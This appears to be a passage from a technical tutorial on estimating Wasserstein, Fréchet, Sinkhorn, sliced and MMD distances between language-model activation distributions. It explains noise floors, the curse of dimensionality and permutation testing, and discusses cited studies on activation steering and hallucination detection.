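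The baseline must use the same sample sizes as the main comparison. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, points out that the common practice of splitting one condition's sample in half violates this requirement. In the example, two halves of 500 activations would have a squared noise floor roughly 25 higher than two samples of 1,000, and subtracting it would remove more than half of the 41.

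The choice of prompts for each sample also matters. If the same 1,000 prompts appear under both conditions and each activation moves by $v$, the best pairing matches every prompt with itself. The estimate is then 6.4 with no noise floor, and subtracting 7,800 from its square would give a large negative number. A better design uses two sets of prompts, A and B. The baseline compares A with B, both under the first condition, and the main comparison replaces A's activations with those for the same prompts under the second condition. Papp and Sherlock's result still applies when the two comparisons share prompts in this way, because B is independent of both versions of A. With separate prompts, the corrected squared distance would typically be 41 give or take about 5, and this design reduces the error to about 0.6.

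The correction is much less reliable when the shapes of the distributions differ. Papp and Sherlock give a two-dimensional example with a true squared distance of 0.42 and one point per sample. Subtracting one distribution's baseline gives 0.25 on average, and subtracting the other's gives −0.25. The table shows three changes in the 4,096-dimensional example, all with a true $W_2$ of 6.4. The last two columns give the approximate expected value of the squared estimate after each correction.

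| Change in every coordinate | True $W_2^2$ | Minus the first condition's baseline | Minus the average of both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.1 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1 | 41 | 820 | 2 |
| Standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.9 | 41 | −740 | 2 |

The first correction makes a change of spread look either enormous or impossible, and the second makes it almost disappear. Only the mean shift is estimated correctly, and a researcher could have found that with less computation by subtracting one average activation from the other. At this sample size, exact matching in 4,096 dimensions adds little reliable information about shape.

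Researchers often put error bars on an estimate with the bootstrap, which draws new samples, with replacement, from the ones they already have. Hung points out that the original samples already differ by chance, so the bootstrap reproduces the upward bias. Narrow error bars also don't show that an estimate is accurate. Weed and Bach prove that Wasserstein estimates stay close to their own average, even though that average is biased. In the example, repeated estimates would vary by only about 0.02 around 88.3. The next section describes permutation tests, which researchers can use to check a difference against the noise floor and judge whether it is real.

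### The curse of dimensionality

The noise floor shrinks with more data, but very slowly. For distributions spread over a region of $d$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than 2, the expected $W_1$ between a sample of $n$ points and its own distribution shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. To see why, we can divide the region into $n$ equal boxes, so that each contains about one sampled point and has sides proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. The sample carries almost no information about where the mass lies within a box, so the transport plan must move a typical bit of mass a distance comparable to the box's width.

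Halving the error therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 8 times as much in three dimensions and about a million times as much in 20. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, measured $W_1$ between pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional standard Gaussian. Even with 10,000 points per sample, the average distance was far from zero. By extending the trend, they estimated that reducing it to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ points.

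Peyré proves that for $d\ge3$, any method of reconstructing a distribution from $n$ samples has a worst-case $W_1$ error of at least order $n^{-1/d}$, even if the density varies by no more than a factor of three. Assuming a smooth density helps, because blurring the samples before comparing them then reduces the error. If the density has one derivative, in a suitable average sense, the rate in 20 dimensions improves to $n^{-1/11}$, but halving the error still takes about 2,000 times as much data. Transport between the blurred samples is also much harder to compute.

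Weed and Bach show that if the activations lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, the rate at which the estimation error shrinks depends on the surface's dimension, usually called the intrinsic dimension. For activations on a five-dimensional surface, halving the error takes 32 times as much data whether the vectors have 50 coordinates or 4,096. They also show that the error can shrink much faster at small sample sizes than at large ones. For example, if activations form a few tight clusters, a modest sample is enough to estimate the fraction of activations in each cluster, and the slower rate begins only when the remaining error is about as small as the width of the clusters.

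The noise floor can itself be used to estimate the intrinsic dimension. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, measure $W_1$ between two samples of equal size from one distribution, then between two larger samples, each $\alpha$ times that size. If the first value is $w$ and the second is $w'$, the estimated dimension is

$$\hat d=\frac{\log\alpha}{\log(w/w')}.$$

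For instance, if quadrupling the sample lowers the noise floor from 10 to 8.7, the estimate is about 10 dimensions. The samples have to be large enough for the $n^{-1/d}$ rate to apply. With ordinary Euclidean distances, even 2,048 images per sample were too few for the handwritten digit 7. In the Gaussian example, going from 500 to 1,000 activations would give an estimate of roughly 400 dimensions, when the true number is 4,096. Block and colleagues warn that a little noise in all directions thickens the surface, so the estimate eventually climbs to the full dimension as the sample grows. An estimate for real activations is therefore best read as describing how fast the noise floor falls over the sample sizes tested.

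### The Sinkhorn algorithm

Sinkhorn's algorithm saves time by solving a slightly different problem. It adds a penalty to the cost of a coupling and minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\|x_i-y_j\|^2+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{p_iq_j}.$$

The penalty is the KL divergence of the coupling from the independent coupling, which spreads each point's mass over all the targets in proportion to their weights. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the penalty's strength. Some software instead takes a length called the "blur" and uses its square as $\varepsilon$ when the cost is a squared distance.

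The optimal coupling for this problem has the form $\pi_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j$, where $K_{ij}=e^{-\|x_i-y_j\|^2/\varepsilon}$. The algorithm starts with every $v_j$ equal to 1 and alternates between two updates:

$$u_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_jK_{ij}v_j},\qquad v_j=\frac{q_j}{\sum_iK_{ij}u_i}.$$

The first update corrects the row totals and the second corrects the column totals. Each update slightly disturbs the totals the other corrected, but the errors shrink with every sweep. One sweep takes about $nm$ operations for samples of $n$ and $m$ points, so the method is practical for larger samples than exact matching is, provided it doesn't need too many sweeps. The number of sweeps needed grows as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

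For two equal-sized samples with uniform weights, Peyré shows that the minimum exceeds the exact squared cost by at most $\varepsilon\log n$. With 1,000 activations, keeping this error below 1 squared unit requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.14. The penalty also gives a positive distance between a distribution and itself. The debiased version, known as the Sinkhorn divergence, corrects this by subtracting two self-comparisons. If $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ is the minimum of the penalised cost, it equals

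$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, $S_\varepsilon$ approaches $W_2^2$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the penalty forces every point's mass to spread over all the targets, and $S_\varepsilon$ approaches $\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2$, the squared distance between the means. A large blur therefore turns a comparison of distributions into a comparison of averages. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2, $W_2^2$ is 1. The Sinkhorn divergence is 0.99 with a blur of 1, 0.65 with a blur of 3.2 and 0.09 with a blur of 10. If the same Gaussians had equal spreads and means 1 apart, it would be 1 at every blur. (With unsquared distances as the cost, a large blur instead gives the square of the energy distance.)

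The blur therefore has to be small compared with the differences in shape that the researcher cares about. A software default may be far too large or too small for a particular layer, since activations vary so much in scale. Running the comparison at several blur values shows whether a result depends on the value chosen.

At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the penalty also makes sampling error shrink at roughly the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, although the constant can become very large when $\varepsilon$ is small. When Peyré compared pairs of samples from the same Gaussian in three and six dimensions, the Sinkhorn divergence and MMD fell at close to this rate, while exact transport fell more slowly.

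Debiasing removes the bias from the penalty, but not necessarily the bias from finite samples. When a sample is compared with itself at a small blur, the best coupling leaves nearly every point where it is, so both self-comparisons are close to zero and subtracting them hardly lowers the noise floor. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the noise floor would remain in the thousands. A very large blur would lower it to about 8, but only because the Sinkhorn divergence would then measure the gap between two sample means.

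### Sliced distances

A different shortcut is to project the activations onto a line, where transport needs only sorting. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the result over all directions $\theta$ of length 1:

$$\mathrm{SW}_2(P,Q)^2=\int W_2(P_\theta,Q_\theta)^2\,d\theta,$$

where $P_\theta$ is the distribution of $\theta\cdot x$ under $P$, and the integral is a uniform average. In practice the researcher draws $L$ random directions, projects and sorts both samples along each, and averages the squared distances. This takes about $Ln(d+\log n)$ steps.

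Peyré proves that for samples of $n$ and $m$ activations with norm at most $R$, the expected error of the sliced $W_1$ is at most $R(1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m)$, regardless of dimension. Averaging over only $L$ directions adds an error of at most $R/\sqrt L$. With 1,000 activations per condition, 250 directions are enough to keep this added error within the first bound.

The sliced distance is on a different scale from $W_2$. A random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any given shift, so a shift of length 6.4 in 4,096 dimensions has a sliced $W_2$ of $6.4/\sqrt{4{,}096}=0.1$. But the noise floor shrinks much more. In the worked example, the sliced estimate would rise from about 0.08 without the shift to 0.13 with it, a far clearer change than the rise from 88.3 to 88.5 in the $W_2$ estimate.

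This sensitivity comes with a loss of detail. Most random projections of a high-dimensional cloud look nearly Gaussian, even if the cloud has clusters, so a difference in clustering can be almost undetectable. A dominant direction is a problem here too, because it contributes most of the spread in nearly every random projection and can hide a shift in other directions.

### One neuron at a time

A simpler method uses only the coordinate axes as directions. The researcher sorts each coordinate's values within each condition, calculates the one-dimensional $W_2^2$ between the conditions, and adds the results across coordinates. When calculated from the exact distributions, this sum can't exceed the joint $W_2^2$, because any way of moving whole vectors also gives a way of moving each coordinate.

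It can be much lower, however, because it ignores correlations. Take two neurons with mean 0 and variance 1 whose readings are jointly Gaussian. In one condition their correlation is +0.9 and in the other it is −0.9. Each neuron has the same distribution in both conditions, so both per-neuron distances are 0. Along the diagonals, though, the standard deviations are $\sqrt{1.9}\approx1.38$ and $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$, and the change of sign swaps them. The joint distance is

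$$W_2=\sqrt{2(1.38-0.32)^2}\approx1.5.$$

The sliced distance over all directions is about 0.71, so it also detects the change. The standard deviation of a probe that subtracts one neuron from the other would rise from 0.45 to 1.95.

Per-neuron transport is nevertheless popular for steering because it works with little data. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduced a method called AcT, which averages each neuron's activations over the tokens of a sentence and learns a map from, say, toxic to non-toxic sentences. It sorts the source values $a$ and target values $b$, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$ by least squares:

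$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i\tilde a_i\tilde b_i}{\sum_i\tilde a_i^2},\qquad \beta=\bar b-\omega\bar a,$$

where $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_i$ are the sorted values minus their means. (The paper prints $\tilde b_i^2$ in the denominator, but least squares requires $\tilde a_i^2$.) Difference-in-means steering is the special case $\omega=1$. The extra parameter lets AcT change a neuron's spread as well, and in Gemma 2 2B the team found that the spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences do differ.

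The team had only a few hundred sentences per condition and cites the curse of dimensionality as a reason for treating neurons independently. It fits the maps one layer at a time, in order, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far each activation moves along the line from its original value $a$ to $T(a)$.

LinEAS, the follow-up method in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), uses the summed per-neuron distance as a training objective. It adds this distance up over many layers and adjusts all the maps together, so that training accounts for each map's effects on later layers. Training on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences cut the rate of toxic output from Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5. With only 32 samples from each group, an estimate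 of the joint distance in thousands of dimensions would be nearly useless, but sorting 32 numbers still gives a usable one-dimensional estimate.

These results show that matching neurons separately can be enough to change a model's behaviour, but not that the steered activations have the target distribution. Rescaling each neuron by a positive $\omega$ and shifting it leaves the correlations at that layer unchanged, so AcT can't turn a correlation of +0.9 into −0.9. The LinEAS objective could also be zero while the correlations are wrong.

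A one-dimensional distance can also describe the shape of a single neuron's distribution without comparing two conditions. *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong et al., 2024) scores neurons by how far their outputs are from a Gaussian and calls the few with very high scores "Wasserstein neurons". *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) calculates the score by running ordinary text through the model and collecting the neuron's output for every token. It then rescales the outputs to mean 0 and variance 1, so that only the shape of the distribution affects the score, and takes the Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian.

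Kong and colleagues then tested what the highest-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer do in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set any negative inputs to these neurons' activation functions to zero, which raised perplexity. To raise it by the same amount using the lowest-scoring neurons, they had to change between 20% and 50% of each layer. Only changing the highest-scoring neurons caused large drops on tests of grammar. On eight other benchmarks, Llama's error rate rose by an average of about 4 percentage points when they changed the highest-scoring neurons and 11 when they changed the lowest-scoring ones.

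This is good evidence that the score identifies neurons with a distinct role. It is weaker evidence for Wasserstein distance in particular, because a different score, based on how far apart neurons map similar inputs, gave the same qualitative result.

### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance uses only each sample's mean and covariance matrix, which go into the closed form for $W_2$ between Gaussians. It therefore accounts for correlations between coordinates but ignores higher-order structure. For $n$ activations in $d$ dimensions, calculating the covariances takes about $nd^2$ steps and the matrix square root about $d^3$. Unlike the Gaussian formula for KL divergence, the formula for $W_2$ doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, so it gives a finite answer even with fewer activations than dimensions. Papers often report the squared value under the same name.

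Dowson and Landau published the formula in 1982, and Heusel and colleagues used it to evaluate image generators in 2017. They passed real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and compared its internal activations for the two sets. This became a standard score, so researchers were already using the Fréchet distance to compare activation distributions before they applied it to language models.

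The distance between fitted Gaussians also has a noise floor. For two samples of $n$ activations from the same $d$-dimensional standard Gaussian, with $n$ at least as large as $d$, the squared distance averages about $d^2/(2n)$. This is about 168 for 50,000 activations of dimension 4,096, and five times as high for 10,000. Comparing scores from different sample sizes can therefore be misleading. Doubling the sample halves the floor, a much faster decrease than with exact matching.

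The next table gives the approximate expected value of each squared estimate before and after the shift of 0.1 per coordinate, using the earlier example with 1,000 activations per condition.

| Estimator | Main running cost | Same distribution | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | $n^3$ | 7,800 | 7,840 |
| Fréchet | $nd^2+d^3$ | 4,850 | 4,890 |
| Per-neuron sum | $dn\log n$ | 26 | 67 |
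| Debiased Sinkhorn, very large blur | $n^2$ per sweep | 8 | 49 |
| Sliced | $Ln(d+\log n)$ | 0.006 | 0.016 |

The shift adds 41 in every row except the last, where it adds 0.01. The estimators with the lowest floors relative to the shift also ignore the most about the distributions' shape. This doesn't matter when only the mean changes, but a researcher who suspects a change in correlations would do better with the Fréchet distance and a sample several times larger than the number of dimensions.

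Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the Fréchet distance this way in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained diffusion models to generate residual-stream activations, using a billion real activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, excluding the first token. To test the results, they compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones, taking only one token from each document. They also measured the distance between two sets of real activations, which gives the noise floor, and between real activations and their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder.

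| Comparison with real activations | Llama 1B ($d=2{,}048$) | Llama 8B ($d=4{,}096$) |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (noise floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The generated activations were closer to the real ones than the autoencoder's reconstructions were, even though the autoencoder starts from real activations and the diffusion model from pure noise. The distances of 5.93 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one are both a little over twice their noise floors, so the higher number doesn't mean a much worse fit. Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones, partly because the two overlap in a plot of the first two principal components. The Fréchet distances support a weaker claim, because they show a clear gap in the means or covariances.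 Even without that gap, the diffusion model might not reproduce clusters and other features that the covariances don't capture.

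## Separating a real difference from sampling noise

Because of the noise floor, a positive distance doesn't prove that two conditions differ. A permutation test checks whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. If the condition has no effect, each activation's condition label is arbitrary, and shuffling the labels should give similar distances. The test works with Wasserstein distances, KL estimates and any other measure.

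### The permutation test

1. Choose the measure, layer, tokens and preprocessing before looking at any results.
2. Collect the same number of activations under each condition.
3. Compute the distance between the two conditions.
4. Pool the activations, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times, for example 999.
5. Count how many shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one.
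6. Report the p-value and the excess, which is the observed distance minus the average shuffled distance.

If $b$ of $R$ shuffles reach the observed distance, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Many researchers use $b/R$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this makes false positives too common. With 100 shuffles and no real difference, $b/R$ falls below 0.001 about 1% of the time, ten times as often as it should.

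Fixing the analysis in advance matters because a researcher who tries five independent analyses and reports the best one has a 23% chance of a p-value below 0.05 even when the conditions don't differ. Any preprocessing that uses the condition labels, such as whitening with each condition's covariance, must be repeated for every shuffle. Equal sample sizes keep the noise floor the same when a study compares several pairs of conditions, but a valid test doesn't require them.

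Suppose a linear probe gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 on four prompts under one condition, and 4, 6, 7 and 8 on four different prompts under another. Pairing the scores from lowest to highest gives differences of 3, 4, 4 and 3, so $W_1$ is 3.5. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight scores as the first condition. Only four of them give a distance of 3.5 or more: the real labelling, the complete separation of 1–4 from 5–8, and the same two with the groups swapped. The p-value is $4/70\approx0.057$. The average distance over all 70 labellings is 1.83, so the excess is 1.67. With four prompts per condition, the smallest possible p-value is $2/70\approx0.029$, which requires complete separation, so this test can never reach 0.01.

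With $R$ random shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) correctly reports 0.00498, or 1/201, for five results that were more extreme than all 200 shuffles. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tested whether the order of applying two steering directions mattered less than it does for random directions. It incorrectly reports $p<0.0001$, which would require at least 10,000 random pairs. It used 100, and the observed value was at their 8th percentile, which gives a p-value of about 0.09.

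### Shuffling prompts, not tokens

Phipson and Smyth note that the permutation test assumes independent observations. Activations for tokens from the same prompt are not independent, because the tokens share a topic, a style and much of their context. If a study uses every token as a point, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole prompts, so that all tokens from a prompt get the same label.

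Shuffling tokens can greatly underestimate sampling noise. Suppose each condition has 20 prompts of 100 tokens, and half the variance of a neuron's readings comes from differences between prompts. Even if the conditions don't differ, the gap between their average readings has a standard deviation about seven times as large as shuffling tokens would suggest. A test at the 5% level would then report a significant difference about 78% of the time. The same problem arises when the data include several paraphrases of one question or several answers to it. In that case, the unit to shuffle is the question.

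When a study runs the same prompts under both conditions, as many do, the researcher should keep each prompt's two activations paired and swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs. Ten prompts give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible labellings.

Exact matching can fail completely in this design. Suppose, as before, that a condition moves each of 1,000 activations by the same vector of length 6.4. The best pairing matches every prompt with itself, so $W_2$ is 6.4 for the real labels and for every shuffle, and the p-value is 1. The length of the average difference between paired activations is a much better statistic. It is also 6.4 for the real labels, but it averages only about 0.16 after random swaps, because the swaps reverse about half of the differences and they mostly cancel.

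If the prompts are not paired, both sets should come from the same pool. Otherwise a significant result may reflect the prompts rather than the condition. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that real prompts can change considerably over time. They used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.96 for 72 pairs of randomly sampled prompt sets, but 0.54 for sets from different periods.

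### Testing many layers

Testing 32 layers separately at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 81% of the time if the layers were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 for 32 layers. A permutation test needs at least 639 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. The researcher can instead apply each shuffle of the labels to all layers at once. For each labelling, real or shuffled, the researcher expresses each layer's distance as a number of standard deviations above that layer's average over all labellings, and keeps the largest value across layers. Comparing the largest value for the real labels with those for the shuffles gives one p-value for the whole set of layers.

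Tests of individual neurons need even more care. Phipson and Smyth describe a genetics study with 30,000 tests and 1,000 shuffles for each. If no gene had any effect, about 30 tests would still have $b/R=0$ and would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. With the same number of shuffles and no real effects, testing 4,096 neurons would produce about four such false positives.

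Vasilenko's study of agent identity documents follows several of these practices. Vasilenko recorded the plan in a code repository before collecting data, applied a Bonferroni correction for three layers and reported permutation p-values from 10,000 shuffles. But the main test is a t-test on 84 distances between only 15 documents. These distances are not independent, because each document contributes to many of them. A permutation test avoids this problem only if it shuffles the documents rather than the distances.

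### Positive controls

A high p-value may mean that the conditions are similar, or only that the test is too weak to detect a difference. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. The researcher splits activations from one condition into two random groups, adds a known vector to every activation in one of them, and runs the test. The power is the fraction of splits in which the test detects the shift. Without the added vector, the test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of splits.

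Trying vectors of several lengths shows how small a shift the test can detect. With 1,000 activations per condition from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, a test based on the distance between the means would detect a shift of length 0.7 about 80% of the time. If the same test found nothing in a real comparison, a much larger shift in the mean would be unlikely, but the shape of the distribution could still have changed.

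The control should therefore resemble the change the researcher expects. To test sensitivity to a change in correlations, for example, the researcher can rotate one group's centred activations within a plane. To test sensitivity to a new cluster, the researcher can replace a few percent of the activations with activations from another kind of prompt.

### A study of hallucinated answers

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, used shuffled labels to study whether a model's false answers vary more than its correct ones. They asked ten open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 200 factual questions about events such as sports finals and film awards. Each model answered every question 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an admission of not knowing, and the team excluded the last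 group. They also dropped questions with fewer than five correct or fewer than five hallucinated answers, which removed about 22% of the cases.

A separate sentence encoder then turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers, so the study compares representations of the finished text, not the models' own activations. For each model and question, the team calculated the distances between all pairs of correct answers and between all pairs of hallucinated answers. The study's Wasserstein distance is the one-dimensional distance between these two lists. It shows whether one group of answers is more tightly clustered than the other. This distance would be zero if the two groups were equally tight but far apart.

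The average Wasserstein distance was 1.02 with the real labels and 0.34 over 100 shuffles of the labels. The real value was above the shuffled average in 87.6% of cases, ranging from 81.5% for Gemma 2 9B to 94.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Roughly half the cases would be above average even with meaningless labels, so these percentages don't show how many results are significant. A result is significant at the 5% level only if the real value exceeds at least 96 of the 100 shuffled values. Still, a threefold difference on average, with the same pattern in all ten models, is good evidence that the two groups of answers differ in how tightly they cluster.

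Ricco and colleagues also compared the lists of distances with a Wilcoxon test, which treats every distance as independent. But 30 correct answers and 120 hallucinated ones would produce lists of 435 and 7,140 distances, all from the same 150 answers, so the test's p-values are likely to be too low. Shuffling the answers' labels avoids this problem.

### Debiased Wasserstein distance

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, turned the shuffled baseline into a score that researchers can reuse. Their benchmark has 448 problems, each of which asks a language model for random samples from a target distribution. For each problem, they compare 100 answers from the model with 10,000 samples from the correct distribution. They then pool the two sets, divide the pool at random 999 times, and calculate the mean $\mu_W$ and standard deviation $\sigma_W$ of the resulting distances.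 The two scores are

$$\widetilde W_1=W_1-\mu_W,\qquad Z=\frac{W_1-\mu_W}{\sigma_W}.$$

The first is the excess, in the original units. The second has no units, so it can be averaged over problems with different scales. On problems that describe a distribution in computer code, for example, GPT-5.4 had an average $Z$ of 10.6. (The paper's printed formula for $W_1$ pairs the sorted values one to one, which requires equal sample sizes. With 100 and 10,000 values, one can use the area between the cumulative distributions instead.)

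The same procedure works for activations, with whole prompts as the units to shuffle. But $Z$ grows with the sample size even if the true difference stays the same, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Shuffled distances also often have a skewed distribution, so the p-value should come directly from the count $b$ rather than from looking up $Z$ in a normal table.

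The excess can also be too low. Suppose a reading is always 0 under one condition and always 1 under the other, with four prompts in each. $W_1$ is 1, with no error, but the shuffled average is 0.26, so the excess is only 0.74. Shuffling mixes the two conditions, which makes each group more varied than either condition was and raises the shuffled average. Reporting the observed distance, the shuffled average and the excess together lets readers see how large the correction was.

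### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Exact matching requires a new search for the best pairing after every shuffle. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids that search. It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two activations are, and compares the average similarity within the conditions with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E[k(X,X')]+\mathbb E[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(X,Y)].$$

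As before, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. The usual estimate from $n$ and $m$ activations is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)}{m(m-1)}-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The unbiased estimate of squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) leaves out the similarity of each activation to itself, which makes it correct on average. When both conditions have the same activation distribution, the estimate averages zero and is sometimes negative, so there is no noise floor to subtract. A permutation test needs the similarities calculated only once, because shuffling the condition labels changes only which similarities count as within a condition or between conditions.

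A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the kernel width. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The kernel $k(x,y)=-\|x-y\|$ needs no width and gives twice the square of the energy distance.

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that the error of an MMD estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions, whereas the rate for Wasserstein distance depends on the dimension. But *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) points out that a small estimation error doesn't guarantee a powerful test, because the true MMD can shrink as the dimension grows.

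Their main example has two Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction and means 1 apart along a single axis. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats in any number of dimensions, so the conditions are in principle equally easy to tell apart. With a kernel width of $\sqrt d$, the squared MMD is approximately

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{1}{e\,(d+2)}.$$

This is 0.0036 in 100 dimensions and 0.00009 in 4,096. The random variation in the estimate falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, so the shift becomes harder to detect as the dimension grows. Shifting every coordinate makes the KL divergence grow with the dimension, which makes the test artificially easy. Reddi and colleagues give this as the reason that one of several earlier experiments suggested dimension hardly matters.

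The kernel width also affects which differences the test can detect. Two activations from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions are typically about 90 apart. With a width of 10, their similarity is around $10^{-36}$, and a few unusually close pairs determine the result. With a very large width, the squared MMD is approximately $2\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2/\gamma^2$, so the test detects only a difference in means. The median heuristic sets the width to the median distance between all pairs of activations. In Reddi and colleagues' experiments, it gave the highest power for Gaussian data, but larger widths worked better for data with heavier tails. If a researcher tries several widths, the permutation test has to account for the selection.

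Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, showed which differences these tests can detect when the dimension and sample size are large. If the total sample size grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the tests detect differences only in the means and the total variance. If it grows faster than that but more slowly than $d^{3/2}$, they also detect differences in the covariances. Finer differences in shape require still more data. For 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is 64 and $d^{3/2}$ is about 262,000. These are growth rates, not exact cutoffs, but they suggest that a test with a few thousand activations may miss clusters that leave the covariances unchanged. The results also cover the energy distance. They assume that no direction has a very large variance, and the massive activations described earlier can violate that assumption.

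### A nearest-neighbour test

In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) propose a test that pools a reference sample with a second sample and finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each reference point. The test statistic is the number of these neighbours that also belong to the reference sample. If both samples come from the same distribution, the expected count is $k\,n_1(n_1-1)/(n-1)$, where $n_1$ is the size of the reference sample and $n$ is the size of the pool. A much higher count suggests that the distributions differ.

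With 250 points per sample and up to 2,500 dimensions, MMD was better at detecting a shift in the mean of a Gaussian. ASK-NN was best when the second sample had a larger spread, while an older test that counts same-sample neighbours in both groups almost never detected the difference. In high dimensions, points from the wider distribution tend to have their nearest neighbours in the narrower one, so the same-sample count falls for the wide sample and rises for the narrow one. Adding the two counts cancels the effect. ASK-NN checks only for unusually high counts, so it would miss the difference if the reference sample were the wider one.

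Zakharov and colleagues then applied the tests to hidden states (activations) from two language models. They compared the token activations of each prompt with those of the model's answer, and used the statistic to predict whether the answer was a hallucination. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

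| Model and dataset | MMD | ASK-NN | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO questions | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, news summaries | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA conversations | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO questions | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-7B, news summaries | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA conversations | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

ASK-NN beat MMD in five of the six comparisons, but the gaps are small compared with the reported uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.07, except for Llama-2 on CoQA. The older neighbour test did about as well as ASK-NN throughout. Sinkhorn divergence was worse than MMD in five comparisons, so transport had no general advantage for this task. These results measure how well each statistic ranks answers, not its power as a test.

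The team also derived a formula that gives p-values without shuffling the labels. On text embeddings, the formula's false-positive rate could differ from the intended 5%, and shuffling corrected this. They leave dependence between tokens as an open problem.

### When a test is enough

Sometimes the main question is whether two distributions differ, and the size of the difference matters less. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, uses MMD to check whether a company that sells access to a language model is serving the model it advertises. It compares how often the advertised model and the served model choose each of several tools, and any reliable difference is informative. Much the same is true when a researcher checks whether a supposedly harmless software update has changed a model's activations.

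A claim about stability also needs a measure of how large the difference is, because with enough prompts a permutation test will detect even a trivial one. The shift of 0.7 in the positive control was less than 1% of the typical distance between two activations, yet 1,000 activations per condition were usually enough to detect it.

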